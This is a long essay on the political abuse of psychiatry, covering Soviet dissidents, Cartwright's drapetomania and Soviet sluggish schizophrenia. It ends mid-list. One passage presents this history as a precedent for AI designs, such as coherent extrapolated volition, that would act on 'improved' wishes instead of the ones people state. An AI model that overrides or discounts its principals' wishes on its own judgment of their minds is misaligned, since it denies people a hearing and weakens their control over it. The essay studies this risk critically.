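# Political abuse of psychiatry as a precedent for AI systems that discount dissenting wishes

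## What it means to treat a wish as a symptom

Political abuse of psychiatry is the use of psychiatric diagnosis, detention or treatment to obstruct people's rights, typically because of their views. The best-known example is the Soviet Union. Human rights campaigner Robert van Voren estimates in *Political Abuse of Psychiatry* (2009) that psychiatric hospitals held about a third of the country's political prisoners in the 1970s and 1980s. Reports of the practice have also come from Romania, Cuba, China and elsewhere.

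Treating a wish as a symptom differs from other kinds of repression, as the example of a petition shows. Suppose someone travels from a Chinese province to Beijing to complain about a local official. If the government refuses to act, even for a bad reason or none, it has still answered the petitioner's demand. If it declares that the complaint comes from an illness, it owes no answer, because a doctor treats a symptom and does not reply to it. According to *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* (van Voren, 2016), many of the people whom the Chinese authorities have hospitalised for non-medical reasons are petitioners of this kind. Officials found them a burden because they kept complaining.

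Putting the complaint down to illness discounts it. Discounting a wish means giving it less weight because of a judgment about the mind that produced it, rather than because of its effects on other people. A wish can lose without being discounted. Suppose a hundred villagers vote on whether to keep a road open, and 60 want it open and 40 want it closed. The 40 lose, but each of their votes counted in full. Or suppose the village council closes the road despite the vote, because lorries keep hitting children there. The council has refused the majority's wish because of harm to others, and the villagers can dispute that reason by counting accidents, without having to prove anything about themselves.

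Now suppose an official rules that 25 of the 60 want the road open only because they are deluded, and strikes out their votes. The count becomes 35 to 40 and the road closes, although no villager has changed his mind and nobody has shown that an open road hurts anyone. If the official had instead counted each of the 25 as half a vote, the road would have stayed open by 47.5 to 40, but he would still have discounted their wishes. Either way, the 25 can regain their full votes only by convincing the official who doubts their sanity that they are sane, and he will judge whatever they say to prove it.

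An authority can blur the line between harm and illness. In December 1969, a general of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, reported on mentally ill people in the Krasnodar region whose intentions he considered dangerous to society. His list, which van Voren (2011) takes from the Soviet archives in *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR*, included people who had tried to leave the country, had tried too hard to meet foreigners, or wanted to found new political parties. One person had suggested a council to supervise the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. The general treated this as especially dangerous, though the only danger was that somebody might adopt the suggestion.

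### What a diagnosis ordinarily permits

In most psychiatric diagnoses, a patient comes with a complaint, the doctor names a condition, and the two agree on a treatment. With some diagnoses, however, the law allows doctors or courts to override the patient's wishes. *Coercion in psychiatric care* (Shah and Basu, 2010) lists the main powers: doctors may admit a patient to hospital and treat him there against his will, restrain or seclude him, and in some places require him to accept treatment while he lives at home. In India, coercion also includes giving medicine without the patient's knowledge. A court may also find that a person lacks legal capacity, meaning that he cannot make a valid decision about his money, his home or his medical care, and may appoint someone else to decide for him.

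Many countries can confine a patient with infectious tuberculosis, so Shah and Basu slightly overstate the case when they call psychiatry the only discipline in which the law can permit coercion in care. But the tuberculosis patient is confined because of the risk to other people, and no one doubts that his request to go home is sincere and his own. In psychiatry, a doctor may conclude that a patient's request to go home is itself a product of the disease.

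Doctors are sometimes right to treat a wish as a symptom. A woman in a manic episode, who has hardly slept for a week, wants to give her savings to strangers. A man with severe depression refuses food because he is certain, wrongly, that he has ruined his family. Either of them may look back after recovery with horror at what they wanted. A doctor who acted on every wish as stated would leave both of them ill, and few people would call that respect. The history of psychiatric abuse therefore cannot show that discounting a wish is always wrong.

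In both examples the doctor has evidence of illness besides the wish. The woman has stopped sleeping, talks too fast to follow, and may have had such an episode before. The man's belief about his family is false, and his relatives can confirm that. By contrast, the Soviet authorities held Konstantin Päts, the former president of Estonia, in a psychiatric hospital in Kazan from 1941 to 1956. Van Voren notes that they counted his constant claim to be the President of Estonia as a symptom of his illness.

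Most cases are harder to see through than that one, partly because no blood test settles whether a belief is a delusion. In *Political abuse of psychiatry in authoritarian systems*, the Irish psychiatrist J. P. Tobin (2013) observes that the profession has kept changing its diagnostic categories. This allows a wide range of opinion about what counts as illness, which makes it easier to describe dissenting political views as paranoia. Tobin also thinks that psychiatry has a greater built-in potential for the abuse of human rights than any other field of medicine. A state that wants to misuse psychiatry can rely on the power to detain and the uncertainty of diagnosis, which are both ordinary features of the discipline.

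### Expedience and ideology

After 35 years of research and campaigning, van Voren puts most cases down to a combination of two motives, expedience and ideology.

Psychiatric confinement is expedient partly because it has no fixed end. A hospital can keep a patient for as long as he holds to his views, or for good, and few people ask when he will come out because, as Tobin remarks, discharge looks like a medical decision and not a legal or political one. Under Stalin, the state had little need of psychiatry to remove its enemies because it had labour camps and mass executions. His successors were less comfortable with open repression. *Abuses of Law and Psychiatry in China* explains that hospitals looked gentler than the camps and could make dissidents and their causes look crazy, and so unworthy of support from abroad. The psychiatric label also stayed with people after their release, and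 Tobin writes that they often found they had lost their marriages and their jobs.

It is less clear whether psychiatry also spares a government a trial. Tobin holds that a government can use it to bypass the normal procedure for deciding guilt and avoid the condemnation that a political trial brings. Van Voren has found that this is often untrue. Dictatorships tend to follow their own rules closely, and in many cases they carried out the same investigation and court proceedings as for any other defendant. They skipped these steps mainly in short hospitalisations in the provinces, when a local authority wanted to frighten someone or settle an old dispute. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a court could follow the full procedure and still rule the accused too ill to attend, a possibility Tobin himself mentions. The hearing would then go ahead without the person who had the most to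 say against the diagnosis.

Authorities can declare someone insane purely because it is expedient. When the philosopher Pyotr Chaadayev published an article in 1836 on the backwardness of Russian society, the authorities of Tsar Nicholas I declared him insane and put him under house arrest for a year. Van Voren thinks they chose the easiest option available and sees no developed policy behind it. He also reports a clear case from the Netherlands, where the Ministry of Defence tried to silence a social worker by falsifying several psychiatric diagnoses of him. The Dutch officials had no doctrine that required them to think he was mad, but they found it useful if others thought so.

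The ideological motive depends on a doctrine that the government has built the best possible society and has the whole population behind it. Such a government has trouble explaining even one sane opponent. If the opponent is considered ill, the government doesn't have to answer his convictions and can go on claiming that it has no opposition. In April 1976 KGB officers met their East German counterparts in Berlin. A report of the meeting cites the fall in arrests for anti-Soviet propaganda and slander of the state, from 124 in 1973 to 89 in 1974, as proof that Soviet society had grown more stable, and adds that half of those arrested were mentally ill. The KGB officers did not count the mentally ill as opponents even when talking to other secret police, with no foreign public to impress.

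The best-known statement of this view comes from a speech that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave to the Third Congress of Soviet Writers on 22 May 1959, which the party newspaper *Pravda* printed two days later. Van Voren and Tobin both quote an abridged version, in which Khrushchev calls crime a deviation that mental disorder frequently causes and says of people who might call for opposition to communism that "clearly the mental state of such people is not normal".

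The official English translation in *The Great Mission of Literature and Art* (1964, under the spelling "Khrushchov") shows how Khrushchev came to call opponents of communism mentally unbalanced. He had been telling the writers about a thief with four convictions who had written to him for help and for whom he had found work. He then imagined someone asking whether communist society would still have criminals. He answered that he could not guarantee it would have none, since people would still fall mentally ill and some of the ill would commit offences, but surely nobody would judge communism by them. To anyone who did oppose communism on such grounds, he would reply that people were fighting against it even now, "but that their mentality is obviously unbalanced".

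The remark was an aside in a speech about literature, and it ordered nothing. Earlier in the speech, Khrushchev had described ideological opponents as people to defeat in argument and then help back into the ranks, not as patients. The usual quotation omits parts of the remark, but the omissions don't make it look worse than it was. The full text is if anything broader, because it includes people who were already fighting communism as well as those who might one day call for others to fight it. The University of Cambridge's *State of Madness*, an account of research by the literary scholar Rebecca Reich, cautiously says that his comments "appeared to sanction" the diagnosis of dissidents. The timing fits, since van Voren dates the systematic hospitalisation of dissidents from the late 1950s and early 1960s. But he also knows of Soviet cases from the two decades before, and the speech is better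 evidence of what a Soviet leader could call obvious in public than of how the practice began.

### Belief and bad faith

Most Soviet psychiatrists, van Voren says, had no contact with psychiatry abroad and truly believed that people who opposed the regime were ill and that compulsory treatment was right for them. Laypeople could believe it too. If a man put his family in danger by walking into Red Square with a protest sign, at a time when nobody did that, madness seemed to many, Reich says, "the only logical explanation". The leaders of Soviet psychiatry were different, and van Voren says that they quite cynically let the state use their profession for repression. They do seem to fit the account that opens *Political Abuse of Psychiatry in the Soviet Union and in China* (2002), in which the state uses medicine as a tool of punishment and adds deception and fraud to the injury. Richard Bonnie,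 an American lawyer who has written at length on the Soviet cases, presents that account there as how things look at first glance.

Some historians object to the word "abuse". *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* argues that it makes medicine sound like a passive tool of politicians, when physicians actively shaped the medicine in question. The objection is fair, and it exposes a problem with the usual definition, which says that abuse has the purpose of obstructing people's rights. A psychiatrist who sincerely believed he was curing someone had no such purpose. "Abuse" remains the established term, and it still fits if we attribute the purpose to the whole arrangement, including the police who chose the patients, rather than to each doctor.

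This history bears on artificial intelligence because some designs for AI systems would serve an improved version of people's wishes rather than their wishes as they stand. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, would have an AI act on what people would want if they were better informed and closer to their own ideals. Such a system needs a way to decide which wishes to take at face value and which to improve. If it decides by judging the minds that produced the wishes, it discounts them in the sense defined above. Its designers may have good reasons for this, as the doctor of the manic woman has. They also need not be hostile to anyone, so the sincere Soviet psychiatrist is a closer parallel to them than the cynical one.

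Bonnie has given two explanations of what turns a medical judgment into political control. In an interview with Psychiatric News, *Rift Changed U.S. Psychiatry*, he called the Soviet experience a warning against letting the state use doctors' skills "without any genuine therapeutic aim", which makes the purpose the problem. Earlier, in a passage that van Voren quotes, he and his Soviet colleague Svetlana Polubinskaya had pointed to "an expansive and elastic view of mental disorder" that took in every kind of unorthodox thinking. The Soviet diagnosis of sluggish schizophrenia was similarly broad and could cover dissent. The two explanations call for different remedies. Honest doctors in independent hospitals would have ended the practice if the purpose was at fault, but if the category was too broad, they would have gone on confining dissenters in good faith until somebody narrowed it.

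## Drapetomania and other diagnoses of revolt

Even a narrow diagnosis can turn dissent into illness. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in New Orleans, described a disease that consisted of a single act, running away, and applied only to enslaved Black people. He called it drapetomania, from the Greek words for a runaway slave and for madness. It has become the standard example of a diagnosis that serves the people in charge, and Jerome Wakefield later used it to test definitions of mental disorder.

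Cartwright wrote at the request of other doctors. In 1849 the Louisiana State Medical Convention appointed him to lead a group investigating conditions supposedly peculiar to Black people, according to *The persistence of history* (Wynter, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). He was hardly neutral, since he owned 14 slaves, according to the psychiatrist George Dawson's history of the diagnosis on his blog, Real Psychiatry (2021).

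Slaveholders also had to explain why enslaved people ran away. In *A Journey in the Seaboard Slave States* (1856), reproduced in the online archive Documenting the American South, the Northern journalist Frederick Law Olmsted described his travels through the South in the 1850s. Virginians assured him that slavery was always and everywhere a blessing to the slave. Yet people kept running away at the risk of severe punishment, including some whose owners fed them well and did not overwork them. A government that claims the whole population's support has the same difficulty explaining why a sane person would oppose it.

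### What Cartwright wrote

In *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race* (1851), Cartwright concedes that medical authorities have never heard of drapetomania, but he says that planters and overseers are familiar with its "diagnostic symptom, the absconding from service". He names no other symptom of the disease itself. He had only the flight and the wish behind it, whereas a doctor who treats a manic patient's generosity as a symptom can also point to a week without sleep. Cartwright writes that a disease of the mind causes flight "in the most of cases", so he must have thought that some runaways were sane, though he gives no way to tell them from the others.

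To call something a disease, Cartwright needed a normal state for it to depart from, and he found one in the Bible. His argument is clearest in a longer version of the passage, which the medical editor Samuel B. Hunt reprinted in *Dr. Cartwright on "Drapetomania"* (1854). Cartwright claimed that the first books of the Bible have a name for Black people which translators had left untranslated, and that it means "submissive knee-bender". He also believed that their knees were more bent than other people's, and he took this as a sign of the same command. He concluded that God had made submission their natural condition. In an 1857 lecture, *Ethnology of the Negro or Prognathous Race*, he argued that ethnology showed subjection to white people to be "their normal condition". Because he treated obedience as the standard of health, a wish to stop obeying was unhealthy by definition, whatever an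 examination of the person might find.

He says he based his account of the causes on observation. He was born in Virginia and studied medicine in Maryland, which was separated from the free state of Pennsylvania only by an unguarded border. He says two kinds of master there tended to lose their slaves: those who were too familiar with them and treated them almost as equals, and those who were cruel, denied them the necessities of life, or failed to protect them from abuse by others. According to him, masters who were known for order and discipline, and whom nobody thought especially good or bad, kept their slaves without guards.

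Cartwright acknowledged that cruelty makes people flee. Most readers would consider cruelty a good reason to flee, and wouldn't see fleeing from it as a sign of illness. But Cartwright argued that because people also fled lenient masters, misery could not be the whole explanation. He concluded that both kinds of master had disturbed what he saw as the slave's natural position. He never considered that someone might want to be free even if his owner was kind, which would explain the same observations without a disease.

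The theory also could not be disproved. Cartwright writes that a slave whose master keeps him in submission and treats him kindly "is spell-bound, and cannot run away". He could therefore explain any escape by saying that the master had been too lenient or too harsh, even if the master had tried to follow his advice.

As a cure, Cartwright first advises masters to treat slaves decently by giving each family a house, good food and clothing, and enough fuel for a small fire at night. He also tells masters to forbid drink and night visits. He says slaves usually become "sulky and dissatisfied" before they run away, and that the master should find and remove the cause. For those who were "sulky and dissatisfied without cause", he reports that slaveholders along the border favoured whipping, based on their experience. If a slave still tried to raise his head to the level of his master, Cartwright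 says, "humanity and their own good" required punishment until he submitted.

Cartwright prescribed whipping before any escape, as a treatment for discontent that the owner judged to have no cause. If a man was sulky because he was cold or hungry, Cartwright wanted the master to listen and put it right. But he did not recognise slavery itself as a cause, because he considered submission the healthy state of enslaved people. He therefore gave weight to the wishes that an owner could grant without freeing anyone, and none to the wish to leave.

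The diagnosis changed little in practice. Slaveholders already whipped people they suspected of planning to run away, which they called "whipping the devil out of them". The new name allowed them to think of the whipping as medical care.

### Dysaesthesia aethiopica

In the same paper, Cartwright described another disease, for enslaved people who stayed but worked badly. He named it dysaesthesia aethiopica, meaning a dulling of sensation in Black people. He wrote that those who had it broke tools, hurt horses and cattle, cut down the crops they were hoeing, and quarrelled with their overseers. They wandered about at night, dozed through the day, and seemed not to feel punishment. This time he also claimed physical evidence, namely partly numb skin and bodily lesions that were "always present". He claimed that an idle person did not fill his lungs, so his blood lacked oxygen and could not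 stimulate the brain and nerves. His remedy, quoted in the Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005), was hard work in the open air and sunshine.

Overseers called the same behaviour "rascality", which implied that it was deliberate. Cartwright thought it only looked deliberate and came mostly from a stupor of mind and nerves. Faber, Khanna Roy and colleagues (2023), in *The weaponization of medicine*, read these acts as normal acts of survival and resistance. If this reading is right, the overseers understood the workers better than the doctor did. An overseer who cursed a man for deliberately breaking a hoe at least accepted that he had meant to do it. Cartwright's explanation sounded kinder, but it denied that the man had acted deliberately and so ruled out the possibility that he was objecting to something.

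Northern doctors had argued that slavery itself degraded the mind. Cartwright answered that they had "noticed the symptoms, but not the disease from which they spring". As evidence, he claimed that Black people whose families had been free for generations suffered most and those who had recently left the South suffered least. Solid figures showing this would have challenged the Northern explanation, but he gives none in the passage. He had also made the comparison easy to win by declaring that nearly all free Black people without a white person to direct them had the disease. Together, his two diagnoses covered slaves who fled, slaves who stayed and resisted, and Black people who had never been slaves, which left working willingly for a master as the only healthy course.

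### Praise and mockery

Other physicians took Cartwright seriously, though they didn't necessarily accept his theories. *Dr. Samuel A. Cartwright* (1852), an unsigned notice in a medical journal, ranks him among the most eminent physicians of the South and praises his honesty, learning and solid judgment. It also describes his recent controversies. Cartwright believed he had passed a catheter along a Fallopian tube, which a colleague doubted was possible, and he was losing an argument about what makes the blood circulate. His "philosophy of the negro constitution", according to which Black people had less mind because they consumed less oxygen, had drawn "a swarm of critics". The writer expected it to win little favour, because it was under attack even in the extreme South, where it should have found support.

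The notice is good evidence of Cartwright's standing and of the doubts that even admirers had about his racial medicine. But it does not mention drapetomania, so it is not evidence of what Southern doctors thought of that disease.

Hunt reprinted Cartwright's article in December 1854 as a joke. He had found it in an Atlanta monthly, the *Georgia Blister and Critic*, and he introduced it with solemn praise for its "cautious induction". He regretted that he had seen few cases, living in the North, and that bedside observation was difficult because "the unfortunate patients never went to bed at all". He attributed their obstinate tendency to travel northward to a disturbance of their vital electricity that aligned them with the magnetic needle. He wrote that the condition ended north of the Great Lakes, where the patient broke into a dance and appeared well.

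Hunt mocks the dancing fugitive too, but his satire contains a serious argument. A mental disease should not stop at the Canadian border. If the symptoms disappear when a person reaches a place where nobody can force him back, the obvious explanation is that he wanted to get there. Hunt adds a Northern disease, *effugium discipulorum*, which makes schoolboys leave the classroom for fields and orchards. He observes that whipping has been the accepted cure since Solomon, though everyone knew that schoolmasters beat truants to enforce attendance, not to treat a disease.

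Olmsted mocked the diagnosis as well. Planters in colonial Virginia had bought white convicts and bond-servants, and early newspapers carried advertisements for English, Irish, Welsh and Scottish runaways. Olmsted concluded that drapetomania seemed to have been more common among whites than among Black people, which Professor Cartwright had failed to mention. The bond-servants had the same symptom in much the same circumstances, so race was not needed to explain it. Olmsted attributed it to a "natural instinct of freedom", though even he compared this to the wild instincts that sometimes reappear in domesticated animals.

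Olmsted also reports that on every plantation where he asked, at least one field hand was off work with some complaint, and that almost every owner or overseer he met suspected the invalid of pretending. A North Carolina slaveholder told him an overseer's story about a man who was sulky and said he could not work. The overseer looked at his tongue, found it clean, beat him and sent him to the field. The man was dead two days later. Slaveholders suspected enslaved people who said they were sick of lying, and the diagnosis of drapetomania treated those who wanted to leave as sick without knowing it, so both disregarded what enslaved people said about themselves.

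### A disease without known patients

No evidence has come to light that a doctor ever admitted a patient to an asylum for drapetomania. Dawson says that none of the thirteen asylum superintendents who formed a national association in 1844 used the term or admitted anyone on that basis. Only one American asylum of the period, the Eastern Lunatic Asylum in Williamsburg, Virginia, accepted enslaved patients. Dawson quotes the historian Wendy Gonaver, who worked through its archives and remarked on the "conspicuous absence of these so-called conditions" there. He also relies on the historian Christopher Willoughby, who found that few physicians took up the idea because it was so far outside the medical norms of its day.

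Asylum records are a poor guide to whether slaveholders used the diagnosis, because owners wanted runaways' labour and would gain nothing by sending them to a hospital. If a planter read Cartwright and whipped someone for drapetomania, he had no reason to write down a diagnosis, so the whipping would look like any other in the plantation's books. Nobody can therefore rule out that the idea affected what some slaveholders did, but accounts that present drapetomania as a routine diagnosis have no cases to support them.

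Later writers have also overstated Cartwright's credentials. Shattuck, in *Memoir of Dr. S. A. Cartwright* (1873), says he studied under Benjamin Rush, the most famous American doctor of the founding period, and graduated from the University of Pennsylvania. The university has no record of him. He graduated from Transylvania University in Kentucky in 1823, ten years after Rush died. He also never held a post in the medical department of the University of Louisiana, although Olmsted wrote in 1856 that he was at that university, Faber and colleagues repeat the claim, and the French reference site DicoPolHiS calls him a professor of psychiatry. These errors matter because they connect the diagnosis to the founders and institutions of American psychiatry, which is the main reason it looks like official practice.

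The same goes for the claim that Cartwright's treatment included cutting off toes, which the Jim Crow Museum mentions without giving a source. The passage that Hunt reprinted recommends whipping but does not mention amputation. Face2Face Africa notes that Stedman's medical dictionary still listed drapetomania in 1914, but defined it as an insane impulse to wander, without mentioning slavery.

Dawson goes further and holds that Cartwright has nothing to do with psychiatry, which did not yet exist as a profession. He is right about the patients and the credentials, but Cartwright still had an audience. Willoughby says in *Slavery and Disability Discourse* that Cartwright caught the attention of many white Southerners, and in the conference paper *Running away from Drapetomania* calls him a true believer in both his racism and the new scientific medicine. *Cotton Is King*, a collection of pro-slavery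 essays, still included his account of dysaesthesia aethiopica in 1860, according to UNC Libraries' *Etiology and Genetics*. Even a slaveholder who never called a doctor could accept Cartwright's argument that, if flight was a disease, runaways were no evidence against slavery.

### Other rebels, other names

Rush never taught Cartwright, but he too had given a medical name to a political passion. His *Medical Inquiries and Observations* includes an essay on how the American Revolution affected the human body. Rush, who had signed the Declaration of Independence, thought the war had improved its supporters' health. Many loyalists, who sided with Britain, had broken down. Rush called their condition *revolutiana* and classed it as a form of hypochondria. He attributed it to fear for their lives and property, loss of influence, changes in diet as prices rose, and the persecution they suffered.

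Rush also diagnosed people on his own side. He wrote that an "excess of the passion for liberty" after the victory had produced opinions and conduct "which could not be removed by reason nor restrained by government" (quoted in *Drapetomania*, Myers's 2014 dissertation on Cartwright). He considered this a form of insanity and named it *anarchia*.

Rush attributed the loyalists' illness to what had happened to them and did not count their wish to remain British subjects as a symptom, but in *anarchia* he treated the political opinions themselves as the illness. He required that reason be unable to remove them, which resembles the usual description of a delusion, but carefully considered political opinions also tend to withstand argument. His other requirement, that government be unable to restrain them, has no medical content.

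In Prussia, the doctor Carl Theodor Groddeck wrote his medical dissertation on what he called the democratic disease, a new form of insanity. He published it in German in 1850, a year before Cartwright's report. Revolutions demanding constitutions and elected parliaments had broken out across Europe in 1848, and governments had since put most of them down. Anybody with democratic views could fit Groddeck's diagnosis, so it covered far more people than drapetomania, which applied only to slaves who ran away.

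A century later the British government commissioned an explanation of this kind from J. C. Carothers, a doctor who worked in Kenya. He was to account for the psychology of the Mau Mau, the Kenyan fighters who had risen against British rule. Wynter and colleagues report that he drew heavily on his 1953 work for the World Health Organization, which described "the African" in general as unstable, impulsive and irresponsible. The fighters' aim was plainly political, but Carothers offered a medical solution. Because he started from a claim about all Africans, he could diagnose any rebel without examining him.

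A government can use a diagnosis like this without hospitalising anyone. The diagnosis applies to a movement or a race, and its intended audience is people who might otherwise sympathise with that group. Those diagnosed still suffer from whatever force the government then feels free to use, but as slaves, prisoners or enemies rather than as patients.

### Ordinary diagnoses and real wards

The Black Americans whom asylums did confine had less memorable diagnoses. After the Civil War, Virginia separated its asylums by race and sent Black patients to the new Central Lunatic Asylum. *Race, Medicine, and the Origins of American Psychiatry*, Natalie Shibley's review of Gonaver's work, reports that the state funded this asylum less well than its white asylums and that the number of patients rose very fast. Staff made patients work on the asylum's farm, which made a profit in some years. Gonaver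 thinks the asylum served partly as "punishment for defying white authority".

That finding is much more serious than anything in Cartwright, and it did not depend on a special diagnosis for rebellion. Shibley notes, however, that the book could have explained Virginia's commitment process more fully. Without that explanation, it is hard to say how many of the patients had been defiant, how many ill, and how many both.

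White psychiatrists blamed the crowding on emancipation. Judson B. Andrews, a Northerner, did so in 1887, pointing out that the Black population had grown by about 35 per cent between 1870 and 1880, while the number of Black people classed as insane had grown by 285 per cent. Cartwright had claimed that freedom made Black people ill, and Andrews used census figures to argue the same. But the number of people recorded as insane depends partly on who is looking for them, and new asylums will find patients whom nobody had counted before. In the twentieth century the Black psychiatrists Ernest Y. Williams and Claude P. Carmichael re-examined hospital data and rejected the claim about emancipation. They found that rates of mental disease among Black Americans varied greatly by region and with how one interpreted the figures.

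*The "Protest" Psychosis*, a 1968 paper by the psychiatrists Walter Bromberg and Franck Simon, openly made protest part of a diagnosis. It described a psychosis in Black men whose delusions drew on Black nationalism and Islam and centred on hostility to white people. Psychotic people take their material from the world around them, so an American who became psychotic in the 1960s might well have had delusions about race. Bromberg and Simon could be read charitably as recording only what the delusions were about, in which case a doctor would need evidence other than a man's politics to show that he was ill. But they blurred the difference between politics and illness by putting protest into the name and treating hostility to white society as part of the clinical picture. A doctor who looked for that hostility would also find it in militants who were sane.

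Jonathan Metzl, a psychiatrist and historian, took the title of *The Protest Psychosis* (2010) from Bromberg and Simon. For the book, he read the records of the Ionia State Hospital for the Criminally Insane in Michigan. Earlier in the century, many patients diagnosed with schizophrenia there were white, including women who had committed minor offences or failed to cope as housewives. In the 1960s and 1970s, patients with the diagnosis were increasingly Black men from Detroit, and their charts emphasized hostility and danger. Popular ideas of the illness changed in the same direction. Faber and colleagues write that before the 1960s the media tended to associate schizophrenia with white women worn down by motherhood and housework, though they acknowledge that clinicians may have seen it differently.

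Metzl connects the shift partly to the second edition of the official diagnostic manual, also from 1968, which described the attitude of patients with paranoid schizophrenia as frequently hostile and aggressive. The wording does not mention race or politics, and the people who wrote it may not have had either in mind. But the doctors who applied it in Michigan worked near a city where Black residents had fought the police in the streets in 1967, and an angry Black man now matched the description more closely than a withdrawn white woman did. Metzl thinks the change came from the language of diagnosis and the way institutions worked, rather than from a few racist doctors, and that well-meaning clinicians could take part in it.

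Metzl's evidence comes from one unusual hospital. Patients reached Ionia through the courts, so a change in whom the Detroit police arrested would have changed its wards even if doctors had diagnosed exactly as before. The charts also record the doctors' view, so they can show that a psychiatrist wrote down a man's anger as a symptom, but often not whether the man was hearing voices too. Metzl makes a good case that ideas about race affected who seemed schizophrenic. He cannot tell us how many of the men at Ionia were well, and the records do not show that the hospital existed to silence activists.

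Faber and colleagues cite research in which Black Americans still receive diagnoses on the schizophrenia spectrum three to four times as often as white Americans. They attribute much of this gap to clinicians who misread distress, for instance by taking a frightened patient for a paranoid one, but they also think that the stress of racism makes some people ill. The British actor David Harewood, whom Wynter and colleagues quote, puts more weight on the second explanation, arguing that living with racial discrimination helps to cause psychosis. Doctors detained him during a psychosis when he was a young man, and he doesn't claim that they were wrong about his illness.

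A man diagnosed with schizophrenia at Ionia is harder to defend than a runaway slave diagnosed with drapetomania, because schizophrenia is a real illness. Nobody now needs an expert to see that drapetomania was not a disease, and Hunt's readers could laugh at it in 1854. The ward at Ionia had patients who plainly suffered from schizophrenia, and some of them were also angry about racism. A sane man with the same diagnosis had to persuade his doctors that he did not have the illness, when they had already recorded his anger at being there as one of its signs.

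## Sluggish schizophrenia, a diagnosis that could include dissent

Sluggish schizophrenia was a Soviet diagnosis of slowly progressing schizophrenia. Doctors could give it to someone who had never had hallucinations, or delusions as Western psychiatrists understood the term. A patient therefore could not rebut it by pointing out that he heard no voices, as an angry man at Ionia might have tried to do. Doctors gave the diagnosis strikingly often to opponents of the regime, but the idea was older than its political use, and much of it came from German-speaking psychiatry.

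### From latent to sluggish

Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who introduced the term schizophrenia, considered hallucinations and delusions accessory symptoms of the illness. He thought the fundamental symptoms, such as blunted emotions, could go unnoticed for years. He called this latent schizophrenia and believed it was very common. *“Early Psychosis” as a mirror of biologist controversies* (Rzesnitzek, 2013) reports that he saw it as the illness itself rather than only a warning sign, writing that "a latent schizophrenia already is a psychosis".

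If the illness began as a slight exaggeration of someone's character, a doctor needed a way to tell the illness from the character. In 1911 Bleuler thought such oddities were probably the first symptoms, but in 1920 he admitted that nobody could yet say how odd a person had to be to count as mentally ill.

The historian Anastassiya Schacht (2023), in *„Was uns Schizophrenie heisst …“*, describes latent schizophrenia as a diagnosis that doctors mostly made in retrospect. Once a patient had become psychotic, the doctor looked back over the preceding years and recognised how the illness had begun. A doctor who wanted to diagnose it earlier had no psychosis to confirm the diagnosis.

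Soviet psychiatrists wanted to diagnose schizophrenia in advance. From 1924, researchers at the Moscow Institute for Neuropsychiatric Prophylaxis studied mild and masked forms of it. The state had closed private practices and set up dispensaries, outpatient clinics where psychiatrists did preventive work with people who usually passed for healthy or merely nervous. The institute's director, Lev Rozenshtein, openly said that this work shaped the scientific categories. In the early 1930s he announced that he had found a separate disease, mild schizophrenia, whose signs included fairly slight anxiety, melancholy and lethargy. Sher and Gibson (2021) report in *Pioneering, prodigious and perspicacious* that another researcher, Oleg Kerbikov, drew particular scorn for declaring that a patient had schizophrenia without any of its symptoms.

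Some colleagues saw the danger. Some thirty years before the dissident cases became known abroad, V. P. Osipov, who headed the Military Medical Academy in Leningrad, complained that Rozenshtein had turned introversion into a disease. He also claimed that unscrupulous officials had arranged for subordinates they had quarrelled with to receive the diagnosis. At a bitter congress in Moscow in 1936, Osipov got mild schizophrenia repudiated. The political climate favoured him, because the Communist Party had just banned psychological methods from schools and workplaces. After the congress the police arrested one of Rozenshtein's allies, N. P. Brukhanskii, who died in the Gulag in 1944.

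According to *Soviet psychiatry and the origins of the sluggish schizophrenia concept, 1912–1936* (2018), participants at the congress criticised the concept of mild schizophrenia but held up sluggish schizophrenia as the model to follow. The concept of sluggish schizophrenia came from Grunya Sukhareva, a child psychiatrist who had observed 107 children and sorted their illnesses by how quickly they progressed. In the course she called sluggish, the illness began before puberty and advanced slowly without a pause. These children were shy, clumsy and unusually sensitive, and had relatives with schizophrenia or a similar temperament. In the course she called rapid, the illness broke out suddenly, during or after puberty, and came and went.

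### Diagnosing a course

Andrei Snezhnevsky, who worked at the same postgraduate medical institute as Sukhareva, adopted her scheme but changed the meaning of "sluggish", which she had used to describe how fast an illness progressed. Schacht explains that Snezhnevsky made it a separate type of schizophrenia, alongside types that doctors recognised by their symptoms, such as catatonia. It could be the first stage of something worse or stay mild, like the *schizophrenia mitis* that Arthur Kronfeld had described in Germany.

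Zajicek (2019), in *The Psychopharmacological Revolution in the USSR*, describes the theory behind this diagnosis. Most psychiatrists had tried to identify separate diseases that could not turn into one another. Snezhnevsky thought that clusters of symptoms did turn into one another, in an order that followed natural laws. He found support in the new drugs of the 1950s. If a patient had both delusions and depression, Aminazine (the Soviet name for chlorpromazine) removed the delusions and left the depression, while Tofranil did the reverse. Under his theory, a doctor should identify a disease by the sequence of its stages rather than by the patient's symptoms on a given day.

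If a disease develops in stages, a doctor who recognises the first stage can diagnose it before the later ones appear. Anatoly Smulevich, a leading researcher on sluggish schizophrenia, listed its stages in *Sluggish schizophrenia in the modern classification of mental illness* (1989). In the latent period, the signs are too faint to count as clinical symptoms. Open symptoms appear in the active period and then fade, leaving mostly "negative" symptoms, which are losses such as a lack of drive or feeling. Someone with no open symptoms could therefore be at the beginning of the illness or near its end. A later psychosis had confirmed Bleuler's latent cases, but Snezhnevsky allowed the illness to stay mild, so a diagnosis could count as correct even if the patient never got worse.

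Schacht thinks it unlikely that Snezhnevsky designed the category to lock up healthy people. Psychiatrists in West Germany, East Germany and Austria were also proposing schemes, and in a country with independent courts and doctors his would have been just another of these. But Soviet doctors worked for a state that treated small departures from its norms as a psychiatric matter, and the signs they were taught to look for reflected this.

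### How a campaigner would meet the criteria

In 1970 two of Snezhnevsky's colleagues, Nikolay Zharikov and Juri Liebermann, wrote official guidance for doctors and researchers on what to regard as schizophrenic. They numbered 76 syndromes but clearly tied only five of them to particular forms of schizophrenia. Schacht quotes from this guidance, and from the Health Ministry's 1983 manual. More signs come from Smulevich himself, who explained the diagnosis to an American delegation in March 1989, according to van Voren (2021), in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia*. The signs that a dissenter was most likely to show were these:

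- "anti-Soviet thinking" and delusions of reformism, the clinical label for a persistent wish to reform society;
- an overvalued idea, meaning one cause that pushes out the rest of a person's life;
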